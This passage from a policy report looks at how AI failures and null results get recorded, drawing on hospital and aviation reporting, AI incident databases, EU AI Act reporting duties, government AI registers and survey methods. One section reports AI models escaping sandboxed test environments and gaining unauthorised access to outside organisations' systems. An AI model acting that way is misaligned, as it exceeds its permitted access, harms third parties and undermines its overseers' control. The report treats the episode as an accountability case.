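Nine of the 15 events were infections that hospitals had to report to a national network under the rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals had reported four of the nine, although those that do not routinely report such infections can lose 1% of their Medicare payments. State rules covered eight events, including two of the nine infections, and hospitals had reported one of the eight. Of the events missing from the states' systems, two contributed to a patient's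 death and two caused permanent harm.

With only fifteen events, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, assuming the events were independent. The office also counted an event as unreported when the hospital didn't know whether it had sent a report. But even 58% would be low for a legal requirement, particularly since the hospitals already had these events in their own systems.

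Earlier work by the same office found that hospitals reported only three of the 293 events from 2008 to state systems, although state rules covered 35. This lower rate is not directly comparable with the five out of 15, because only the 35 included events that hospitals had never noticed.

Hospitals mostly told the office that they had misunderstood the rules or could not find out what had happened. One had not reported an intestinal infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the office's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. It is hard to tell whether a mistake like this is honest or self-serving, because hospitals do not have to report infections that patients already had when they were admitted.

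Of the 79 events that no rule covered, hospitals had voluntarily reported seven to outside bodies for others to learn from. That count leaves out anything they sent to patient safety organisations, because the law keeps those reports confidential.

### Where protection helps and where it does not

Patient safety organisations are the closest thing American hospitals have to ASRS. A 2005 law allowed hospitals to report harm in confidence to these outside bodies, which analyse the reports and advise on improvements. Twenty years later, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concluded that the programme has helped some hospitals but "has fallen short" as a way of learning nationally. Some hospitals were reluctant to share their data because they were unsure how far the legal protection went. Those that did share defined harm so differently that their reports were difficult to combine.

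The comparison suggests that protection works better when people can predict it. A pilot can read four conditions, file a report within ten days and keep the strip as proof. A hospital has to ask its lawyers whether a court might order it to hand over the file. Reporting may also save a pilot's own career, while a hospital that shares an account of an infection mainly helps other hospitals.

ASRS reports grew from 400 a month to more than 10,000 over 50 years, but this does not prove that immunity made the scheme successful. During that time NASA also moved the form online and began to receive reports electronically from airlines' own programmes. No comparable group of pilots went without the waiver, so it is not possible to tell how many reports each feature of the scheme brought in. The FAA's judgement in 1975 that pilots would not trust a regulator with reports of their own mistakes is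 plausible, but the record since then does not settle it.

Airlines' internal programmes also give pilots limited immunity, under agreements between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. These programmes collect details that pilots might not send to a national scheme. But NASA warns that an airline may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad or help its competitors, and that nobody else can learn from what it keeps to itself, as happened with United's warning in 1974. Most of these programmes support sharing their reports with ASRS.

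Immunity would not have brought in most of the harm that hospitals missed, because staff did not think they had anything to report. It also would not prompt a report from a personnel officer who approved an unfair AI recommendation without noticing the unfairness. Hospitals did better at finding harm when they had taught staff to report a specific event, such as a fall, or when software or a records check detected the event. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals for its 2012 study, and none of those hospitals had a list of events that staff must report. The office recommended that federal agencies draw one up, and in 2025 it was still asking them to agree on common definitions of harm.

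Events that are easy to recognize can go unreported too. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that seriously injured a resident and put them in hospital, according to the title of a study the office published in September 2025. Staff are unlikely to overlook such a fall or regard it as a normal side effect of care, so the failure to report is less likely to come from confusion about definitions and more likely to come from the nursing home's interest in its own record.

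People also need a reason to believe reporting is worth the trouble. NASA considers feedback to those who report far more important than efficient storage, and has published lessons from their reports in *CALLBACK* since 1979. Readers opened the newsletter more than 741,000 times in 2023. In the hospitals, 28 of the 40 reported events from 2008 led to an investigation, but only five led to a change in policy. HHS OIG had enough information to follow 48 of the 2018 events that hospitals captured. Hospitals investigated 17 of them and made changes after 11.

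## What AI incident reports add and miss

Public records of AI failures mostly start with a journalist's report, whereas in aviation and hospitals the people involved write the safety reports. If the AI records covered failures as fully as other collections cover successes, officials could use both to get a balanced view of a practice such as human sign-off.

### Two databases built from the news

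The AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report. Most contributors send in a news article they came across, and human editors check that it describes a distinct incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha et al.) gives a total of 1,460 incidents in 2026.

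A few people submit most of the reports. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024 and found that four named people had submitted about half of them. The eight outlets that supplied the most articles were all American or British. The deployers that appeared most often were Tesla, Facebook and Google, which journalists watch closely. A personnel office in a small country would usually appear only if a reporter noticed it.

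The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident, and irrelevant stories. By 2026 the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It lists six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but not necessarily six times as many failures. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a newspaper that returns to a case months later, when the victim sues, may create a second incident. It also includes articles that discuss a type of harm in general and describe no particular event.

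### Six filters between a harm and a database

Suppose the hypothetical ministry's hiring tool is in use and marks down applicants who have taken career breaks. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm like this has to pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Detection: someone must be able to notice the harm. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, so the pattern is visible only to a person who compares many applications.
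2. Attribution: someone must recognise that the AI system caused it. The ministry might put the rejections down to a strong field of candidates.
3. Recording: someone must write it down, and the record must survive. If the ministry deletes its old rankings, nobody can check them.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record must reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist or an applicant's lawyer.
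5. Capture: the database must pick up the report, which is less likely if it appears only in a small local newspaper.
6. Scope: the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

The losses at each filter multiply. If each of six filters lets through half the harms of one type, about 16 in 1,000 reach the database. If each lets through 90% of another type, 531 in 1,000 do. The second type would look 34 times as common as the first even if both were equally common.

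Incident reports readily capture a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral, and also a fatal driverless-car crash, because a regulator investigates it. They capture algorithmic bias moderately well when it ends up in court. They are worst at capturing slow, diffuse harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. The bias in the ministry's hiring tool would probably go unidentified too.

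Null results are very unlikely to enter incident databases. If a review board meets for a year and changes nothing, there is no event for a journalist to report or a database editor to accept. These databases can therefore supply only some of what success stories leave out, mainly failures that caused visible harm.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The AI Incident Database has added 803 incidents since May 2024, more than in its whole history up to then. Three quantities determine how many incidents a database records in a given period:

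recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

As with pilots' reports, the count alone cannot show which of these has changed.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately for two periods and comparing the trends. The analyst first specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the number of opportunities for harm (the exposure), preferably from an authoritative source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts, and gives no answer if the experts cannot agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

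The category depends on the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure. It is "mitigating" if exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls, "escalating" if both are growing, "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per exposure grows, and "receding" if neither is growing.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

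Incident databases were a poor measure of how harm changed. In the OECD's monitor, 8 entries matched in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated harm rose from 2 cases to at least 10,014, almost entirely because of two entries that each summarised a widespread problem.

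Mengesha and colleagues therefore applied figures from OpenAI to an estimate of all American chatbot users. The company had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and had published results on how often its models respond as intended to difficult conversations of this kind.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
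|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Those with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | Just over half |

The number of bad responses rose but their share fell, so the trend counts as mitigating. After allowing for uncertainty in all four estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave the mitigating category a weight of 59%, compared with 10% for escalating and 32% for no clear category.

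This result depends heavily on what one company chose to publish. The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's own assessment of its models, and Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. They also applied the October 2025 figure of 0.15% to both years, so the tripling of conversations reflects only growth in users. They acknowledge that such assumptions may hide differences between products, including the companion chatbots popular with teenagers.

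The method is more convincing where companies have to report. US rules require certain manufacturers and operators to report self-driving vehicle crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues still had to estimate the mileage from industry announcements. They gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

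### When a bias cancels out

Even a very incomplete database can show a trend if it records a constant share of harms. For example, if it records 2% of harms and harms rise from 1,000 to 1,700, its entries rise from 20 to 34, the same 70% increase.

Suppose an incident database records 2% of 1,000 harms in one year and, as press interest grows, 4% of 1,700 harms the next. Its entries rise from 20 to 68. If use of the systems triples over the same period, harms per use fall by 43%, but entries per use rise by 13%. A change in reporting can therefore make a practice that is working look as if it is failing.

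Changes in who contributes data can be hard to spot. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes annual reports on data breaches, using data from investigators, insurers and others. Between one report and the next, breaches at large financial organisations apparently fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in who contributed data. AI incident counts could shift similarly after a wave of lawsuits or a new legal duty to report.

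### Why successes and incidents do not add up to a success rate

Suppose a library of case studies includes 60 ministries where sign-off worked, and an incident database includes 15 where an AI system did harm despite sign-off. Either of the situations below would produce exactly these entries, so we can't conclude from them that sign-off works in 60 cases out of 75, or 80% of the time.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
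|---|---|---|
| Ministries that tried sign-off | 1,000 | 400 |
| Sign-off worked | 300 (60 in the library) | 240 (60 in the library) |
| No detectable difference | 600 (none in either collection) | 100 (none in either collection) |
| Harm despite sign-off | 100 (15 in the database) | 60 (15 in the database) |
| True success rate | 30% | 60% |

Adding more incident reports would not correct the selection bias in voluntarily reported success stories. The stories cover an unknown share of successes, and the reports cover an unknown share of incidents. Neither collection includes null results, where a governance measure had no detectable effect.

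A library of success stories usually has one entry for each project, while an incident database has one for each event. A ministry could appear in both if its hiring tool won praise in March and rejected qualified women in June. The June entry would leave out any errors the officers had caught.

Even sorting the incidents by governance practice would be difficult. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database had fields for the date, the system's developer and deployer, and the people harmed, but too little detail to analyse causes. A reader could not tell whether an official had approved the decision unless the description mentioned it.

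An incident database is more useful for checking individual success stories. Before featuring a ministry's hiring tool, a collector could search for the tool and its supplier, and any match would belong in the case study. Finding none would mean very little, because so few quiet failures pass the six filters. One well-documented incident is also enough to refute a claim that sign-off always prevents a certain kind of harm.

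### Who has to report, and who gets to read it

Legal duties to report incidents could reveal failures that journalists never hear about. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, contains two such duties, and the states of California and New York have passed narrower ones. The table draws on Mengesha and colleagues and on Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*.

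| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, usually to national authorities | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
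| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | From January 2027 |

Of these duties, Article 73 is the most relevant to the ministry because the Act's high-risk category includes tools for ranking job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes it as a duty on providers, so the report would normally come from the ministry's supplier. Mengesha and colleagues say that deployers of high-risk systems also have a duty to report.

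Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date for another group of high-risk systems is 2 August 2028. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the delay did not include Article 73. Suppliers may therefore have to report serious incidents more than a year before they have to meet most of the standards that would help them notice such incidents.

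The Act also requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues, who study attacks on AI agents, warn that the logs may be gone before anyone recognises a gradual attack. The same could happen with unfair hiring, since a pattern in rejections may become clear only after several rounds of recruitment.

The public will see very little of what companies report, so officials who want to learn from failures will still depend mostly on the news. Reports under the EU's two duties go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms. The two American laws do not require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specifically about AI incidents, and they did not expect current or forthcoming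 laws to add much to the public record.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, two leading AI developers published their own failures. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed off and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

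Without the search, the Anthropic incidents might not have passed the first filter. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations that the company managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic also published a denominator, which news stories about incidents seldom include. It found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

The disclosure was still Anthropic's own account. The company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure in the models, and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's incidents. It was also discussing an independent review with METR.

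In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

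*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

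The case for investigating is based on accountability. The models broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. A company that describes its own failure decides what to include, and the AI Office evidently wanted more than the company had given it. If a blog post were enough to prevent an inquiry, companies could use disclosure to limit what others found out. Even the American aviation scheme, which waives penalties for many honest mistakes, does not protect pilots who report accidents.

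But the investigations could also discourage candour. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to look for them. Another company that saw what followed might decide not to search its old test records, like the sellers who avoid collecting data on quality. This is a prediction based on incentives, and the investigations are too recent to test it.

Suppose a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming to light. Since the maximum fine is 3% of sales, the expected fine for concealing it is at most 0.6% of sales. A company that cares only about fines will disclose the incident only if it expects a smaller fine for doing so. Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, which could encourage or discourage disclosure. The Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the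 EU AI Act*, but this assurance is much weaker than a promise of a lower fine.

How much the deterrent matters depends partly on whether the Act covers incidents during testing, which is unsettled. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers testing, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the Act does not apply, companies do not have to report such incidents, and the public depends on voluntary disclosures, which an inquiry might discourage. If it does apply, a company that hides a serious incident may be breaking the law, which gives it a reason to come forward. Even then, a company can report only what it has found, and the record of American hospitals suggests that a legal duty does not guarantee a report.

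## Ways to obtain failures and null results from AI deployers

People who collect AI cases usually can't force anyone to admit a failure, but they can choose which projects to ask about before anyone knows how they turned out, and they can make disappointing results less risky to share.

### Recording the plan first

Prospective registration means recording a project and its measures of success before anyone knows the results. Before the hypothetical ministry introduced human sign-off, it would list in a public register the offices that would use it, the comparison offices, the outcome it would measure and the date it would report. If it registered the share of women on shortlists but later presented a fall in complaints as its main result, readers would notice. The collector could also use the register to see which reports were overdue and whom to ask for them.

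Medicine has the most experience with obtaining failures and null results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

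Twelve of the 25 later trials still found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of these trials could have claimed success, which is close to the rate before 2000. The published papers for seven of the 30 earlier trials did not specify a main outcome.

Other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some of them as explanations. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, and drug companies supported nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. Because registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample, the comparison cannot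 separate the effect of registration from these other changes. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had also started before 2000, so researchers may have registered some of them after they had begun. The twelve favourable secondary results are better evidence because they don't depend on comparing two periods.

Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so their study provides little evidence about trials that go unpublished. Registration could also help with missing projects, but only if people register. Medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, yet Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) reported in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* that many trials remained unregistered or were registered late. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 studies, estimated that the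 share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. No journal has similar power over ministries, but a finance ministry could withhold part of an AI project's budget until the project has a dated registry entry.

A registered report goes further, because a journal agrees to publish a study based on its question and method, before seeing the results. Editors then can't reject a null result as uninteresting, and researchers have a good reason to write it up.

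*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. An earlier conference version, *Positive result rates in psychology*, explains that partial support counted as support.

Some of that gap may come from topic choice, since researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt or for repeating disputed experiments. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced bias a plausible factor but do not attribute the whole gap to it. Registration without a promise of publication may achieve less. Comparisons of preregistered and ordinary psychology studies have given conflicting results.

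The OECD could adapt the idea by reviewing a ministry's plan to test sign-off in ten of its twenty offices and promising to publish the result whatever it is. This would work only for projects that have not started, and the first results might take a year or more. A ministry could also withdraw if the figures look bad, so the OECD should publish the list of accepted plans at the outset and keep withdrawn plans on it.

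### Asking for every project

A collector can ask an organisation for all the projects it has already begun instead of the best one. Suppose each ministry has five AI projects, and each project has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so 83% of submissions will be successes if every ministry submits its best project, compared with about 30% if every ministry submits all five.

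The request should cover every project that started in a given period, such as 2024, whether or not it is still running. A request for completed projects would leave out many of those that ministries abandoned. This method works best where someone has kept a list of projects from the start. The government units that tested nudges could supply all their trials because they had recorded each one.

An inventory of AI projects does not reliably reveal failures if organisations can decide what counts as a project. NASA listed 18 uses of AI in the US government's 2024 inventory and 425 in 2025. According to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article on the technology news site FedScoop, a NASA spokeswoman said that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had begun to include research and development. A ministry could similarly merge three failed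 pilots into one successful programme. Counting contracts or separate software systems would leave less room for this.

Workload is another obstacle, since a ministry with 80 projects will not write 80 case studies. A collector could ask for one line on each project, giving its start date, current status and any measured result, and then pick two at random for the ministry to describe in full.

### Sampling from public registers

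If a government keeps a register of its AI systems, a collector can draw projects from it at random. Teams don't have to volunteer to be selected, so the sample includes projects whose teams would not have answered a call for success stories. If every selected team responded, a random sample of 200 projects would be enough to estimate a failure rate of 30% to within about 6 percentage points.

The largest such list is the US federal AI use case inventory. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, describe systems that agencies have deployed or are piloting, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop reports that roughly 9%, or about 325 projects, have been retired. Someone looking for failures could start with the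 retired projects, although an agency may also retire a system because it has bought a better one.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list uses at every stage, from development to retirement, and tells them not to withhold entries from the public to avoid embarrassment.

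The inventory still doesn't list every attempt. It leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. The Department of Justice has called its own list incomplete because the law restricts what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. OMB also defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory, so a pilot that starts in February and ends in October may never appear. Agencies have to list a retired use only once.

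The inventory also does not record how projects turned out. Agencies state the expected benefits of each use, but there is no field for the benefits they achieved or their reason for retiring a system. A collector can use the inventory to choose whom to ask for this information.

Projects are hard to follow from one year's inventory to the next. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to link entries across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked them. By comparing names and descriptions, they matched 1,332 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 to an entry from 2025. The projects in the other 801 entries may have ended, merged with other projects or changed their names. A collector who ignored these entries could miss many of the failures.

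A random sample should come from the whole list of uses, not only those labeled "high-impact". Agencies have to answer extra questions about risk for high-impact uses, but they apply the label themselves. Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, Das and colleagues found that 44 had fallen outside the high-impact category by 2025. Twenty-eight of the 44 had gone straight to "not high-impact", and agencies gave no reason for 18 of those. Among deployed systems that kept the label, the question about potential impacts was blank in 45% of entries, most of them from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

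The 2024 form had a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and the answer was no for more than 60% of entries. The 2025 form doesn't include that question, so the newest list is a poor guide for collectors who want to know which systems have a person checking them.

Collectors should also save a dated copy of any register they use. GovExec gives the 2024 total as 1,757, while Das and colleagues worked from a file with 2,133 entries, so the inventory grew by 106% or 69% in a year, depending on the starting count. Agencies also overwrite old answers. In 2024, the entry for one Veterans Affairs model that estimates patients' care needs listed race, sex and age among its inputs, but in 2025 the same fields were blank.

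The British register is much smaller. Public bodies describe their systems under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government in February 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of which had appeared in the previous twelve months. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* more recently counted 136 records from 73 public bodies. With so few records, a collector could contact every team instead of sampling.

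The rule alone did not produce the growth. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. Her team drew up a plan for working with departments. The government then met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools it had identified in departments by March 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The target did not cover the many public bodies attached to those departments.

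The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires records only for tools that have reached the pilot stage and that either deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them. Projects that fail in development can therefore stay off the register. Teams are supposed to mark a tool as retired when they stop using it, but Pi, Li and Singh (2026) point out in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that nobody outside the organisation verifies the records and there is no penalty for neglecting them.

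One example is a tool that two English police forces planned to use to grade the risk of domestic abuse. The forces published a detailed record in 2022, listing 46 risk factors and promising an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the record still had no assessment. The forces had put the tool on hold, but readers of the record could learn that only from other sources.

Some projects in any random sample will be impossible to check, and a collector should keep them in the sample rather than replace them. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of tests used to measure AI systems, drew ten tests at random and could not complete its checks on seven, often because records were missing. It kept all seven in the sample because replacing them would have selected for tests with good records. Similarly, a collector who replaces every ministry that has lost its files will learn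 only about ministries that keep good files, and those ministries may also run their AI projects more carefully.

### Making a failure safer to describe

Random sampling can identify the right people to ask, but it gives them no reason to be candid. US agencies had until April 2026 to make their high-impact AI systems comply with risk rules or stop using them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. Some of these changes may have been correct, but they show why it is hard to rely on the same document both to learn about a system and to decide whether it may stay in use.

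The usual solution is to have an organization without enforcement powers ask about failures, as NASA did for aviation. For AI, a university or a national statistics office could interview the officials who ran a project and publish the findings without names. This is most useful for failures that officials know about but would not report on a public form.

A little evidence suggests that a less threatening setting encourages candour. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed an official whose agency had asked a vendor to fill in an AI FactSheet. The official thought the vendor had made an honest attempt because it felt safe in the relationship and knew that the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'". This is one buyer's impression of one seller that wanted its business, so it is weak evidence that a ministry with nothing to gain would be as candid.

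The same interviews show that freedom of information laws are a practical obstacle. Vendors treated anything they wrote to a government as public because competitors could request it. If the interviewer is a public body, officials may have the same worry about their own answers. Before the first call, the interviewer should find out which notes it could be legally required to release, and promise no more confidentiality than it can provide.

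Removing names may not be enough to keep a deployer anonymous. Kuehnert and colleagues also altered job titles and descriptions of agencies, and for the most sensitive quotations they left out the code that stood for the speaker. That may be enough to hide one American city among hundreds, but if only one ministry in a small country uses AI to rank job applicants, any useful description will identify it. The interviewer could combine several similar cases into one account, but this would lose the details that make case studies worth reading. Readers also can't check an anonymous story, so the interviewer should examine the project's documents before removing the name.

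Delayed publication is an alternative when the risk of disclosing a failure is temporary. An official could write an account while memories are fresh and leave it with the collector until the contract with the supplier ends or two years have passed. This helps with concerns about embarrassment and procurement, but less with lawsuits, which can be filed years later. Delay is also a poor choice when other users need to know about a hazard now.

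Delay is especially harmful in AI because systems change so quickly, as METR's two trials of coding tools illustrate. A two-year-old failure report may describe a product that no longer exists, so the collector should print the dates and system version with each report. Lessons about how officers behave, such as when they approve recommendations without reading the file, will probably last longer than lessons about the software.

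A collector can ask organisations directly which measures they have given up, even without promising confidentiality. Most collections record little about whether or when measures ended. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a catalogue of 131 projects that involved the public in shaping AI, records the lead organisation and the method of participation for every project but an end year for only 29. Some of the others may still be running, but a reader can't tell which.

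Asking "Did any of your measures fail?" makes it easy for deployers to say no. They can more easily give an honest answer to "Which measures have you changed, paused or dropped since January 2025, and why?" because it implies that change is normal. The collector can then sort the answers into Lee's three types of failure: poor execution, no benefit in a sound test, and unclear cases. The form also needs an option for reasons unrelated to results, such as a budget cut.

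Open-ended questions can produce uninformative answers. US agencies had to explain why certain systems that seemed high-impact did not count as high-impact. Das and colleagues read 109 of these explanations and found only 69 different texts. All 32 from the Department of Justice were the same sentence, which restated the official definition. Requests for a date, a number or a specific example are harder to answer with a stock phrase.

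### Randomised response

Some officials will not admit a failure even to a confidential interviewer. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, lets researchers estimate how common failure is without learning who failed.

Each official looks at the last digit of a banknote's serial number without showing it to anyone. If the digit is from 0 to 6, the official considers the statement "our measure failed". If it is 7, 8 or 9, the statement is "our measure did not fail". The official tells the researcher only whether the statement is true. About 70% of officials will have answered the first statement and 30% the second, but the researcher does not know which statement any one official answered.

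If f is the true failure rate, the share of officials who answer yes should be:

share answering yes = 0.7 × f + 0.3 × (1 − f)

Suppose 42% answer yes. Then 0.42 = 0.3 + 0.4 × f, so f is 0.3 and the estimated failure rate is 30%.

Among 1,000 officials, about 210 would say yes because their measure failed and they drew the first statement, and about 210 would say yes because their measure did not fail and they drew the opposite statement. Anyone who learns that a particular official said yes therefore knows only that there is an even chance the measure failed.

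Randomised response protects officials but makes the estimate much less precise. If 400 officials answered a direct question honestly, the standard error of a 30% failure rate would be 2.3 percentage points. Randomised response raises it to 6.2 points, so the researcher would need about seven times as many officials for the same precision. With randomised response and only 100 officials, the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 54%.

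The method also depends on officials following the instructions. If a cautious tenth of them always say no, whatever their results, the share answering yes falls from 42% to 37.8%, and the estimated failure rate drops from 30% to about 20%. If fewer than 30% say yes, the estimate becomes negative, which in a large survey is a sign that many people are not following the rules. Using a banknote instead of a random number on the researcher's website may help, because officials can see that nobody else knows which statement they drew.

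Many officials will not know whether their measure failed, because nobody checked. The researcher should first ask openly whether they measured the results, which is a less sensitive question, and use the banknote method only with those who did. The method would suit a survey of a thousand or more deployers. It yields a failure rate but doesn't explain what went wrong, so it would have to be combined with interviews.

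### What published failures can change

Publishing a failure helps only if somebody acts on it. One of the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list, from the Women's Health Initiative, tested whether hormone treatment with oestrogen and progestin protected older women from heart disease. In 2002 the researchers reported that the treatment had increased cases of heart disease. According to an economic analysis that Kaplan and Irvin cite, the trial reduced breast cancer and heart disease over the following decade and returned an estimated $140 or so for every dollar spent on it.

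That result could change medical practice because a large trial with a control group gave doctors reason to apply it to their own patients. A single ministry's account of failed sign-off would justify much less. Other ministries could check whether their officers make the same mistakes, but abandoning the rule would be premature. If several ministries published careful comparisons that found no benefit, the case for dropping or redesigning sign-off would be much stronger.

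Reports of failures and null results from AI deployers are scarce. The British police record lists risk factors, but a sentence explaining why the forces had put their tool on hold might have helped other forces more.

### A redesigned call for cases

A collector could combine several of these methods in one call. Suppose it wants to know how human sign-off has worked, and a government's register lists 1,200 AI systems requiring sign-off that were in use, on trial or retired at some point since January 2025. The current American inventory does not record which systems require sign-off.

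The collector saves a dated copy of the register, draws 150 systems at random and announces the sample size before contacting anyone. It keeps every system in the sample. If a team no longer exists, the collector asks the ministry that employed it. An open call for volunteers can continue if the collector labels those cases as volunteered and excludes them from its statistics.

Whereas the Hiroshima questionnaire mostly asks about procedures, this form would ask about what happened:

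1. When did sign-off begin, and is it still in use, changed, paused or dropped?
2. Before it began, what result did you plan to measure? Attach the dated plan, or state that there was none.
3. What was that result before and after sign-off began, and in any comparable offices without it? Give the counts behind any percentages.
4. How many recommendations did officers review in the last full month, and how many did they overrule?
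5. Describe the most serious error that officers missed, or state that nobody has looked for missed errors.
6. What have you changed or dropped, and was the reason poor execution, no benefit in a sound test, an unclear result or something unrelated to results?

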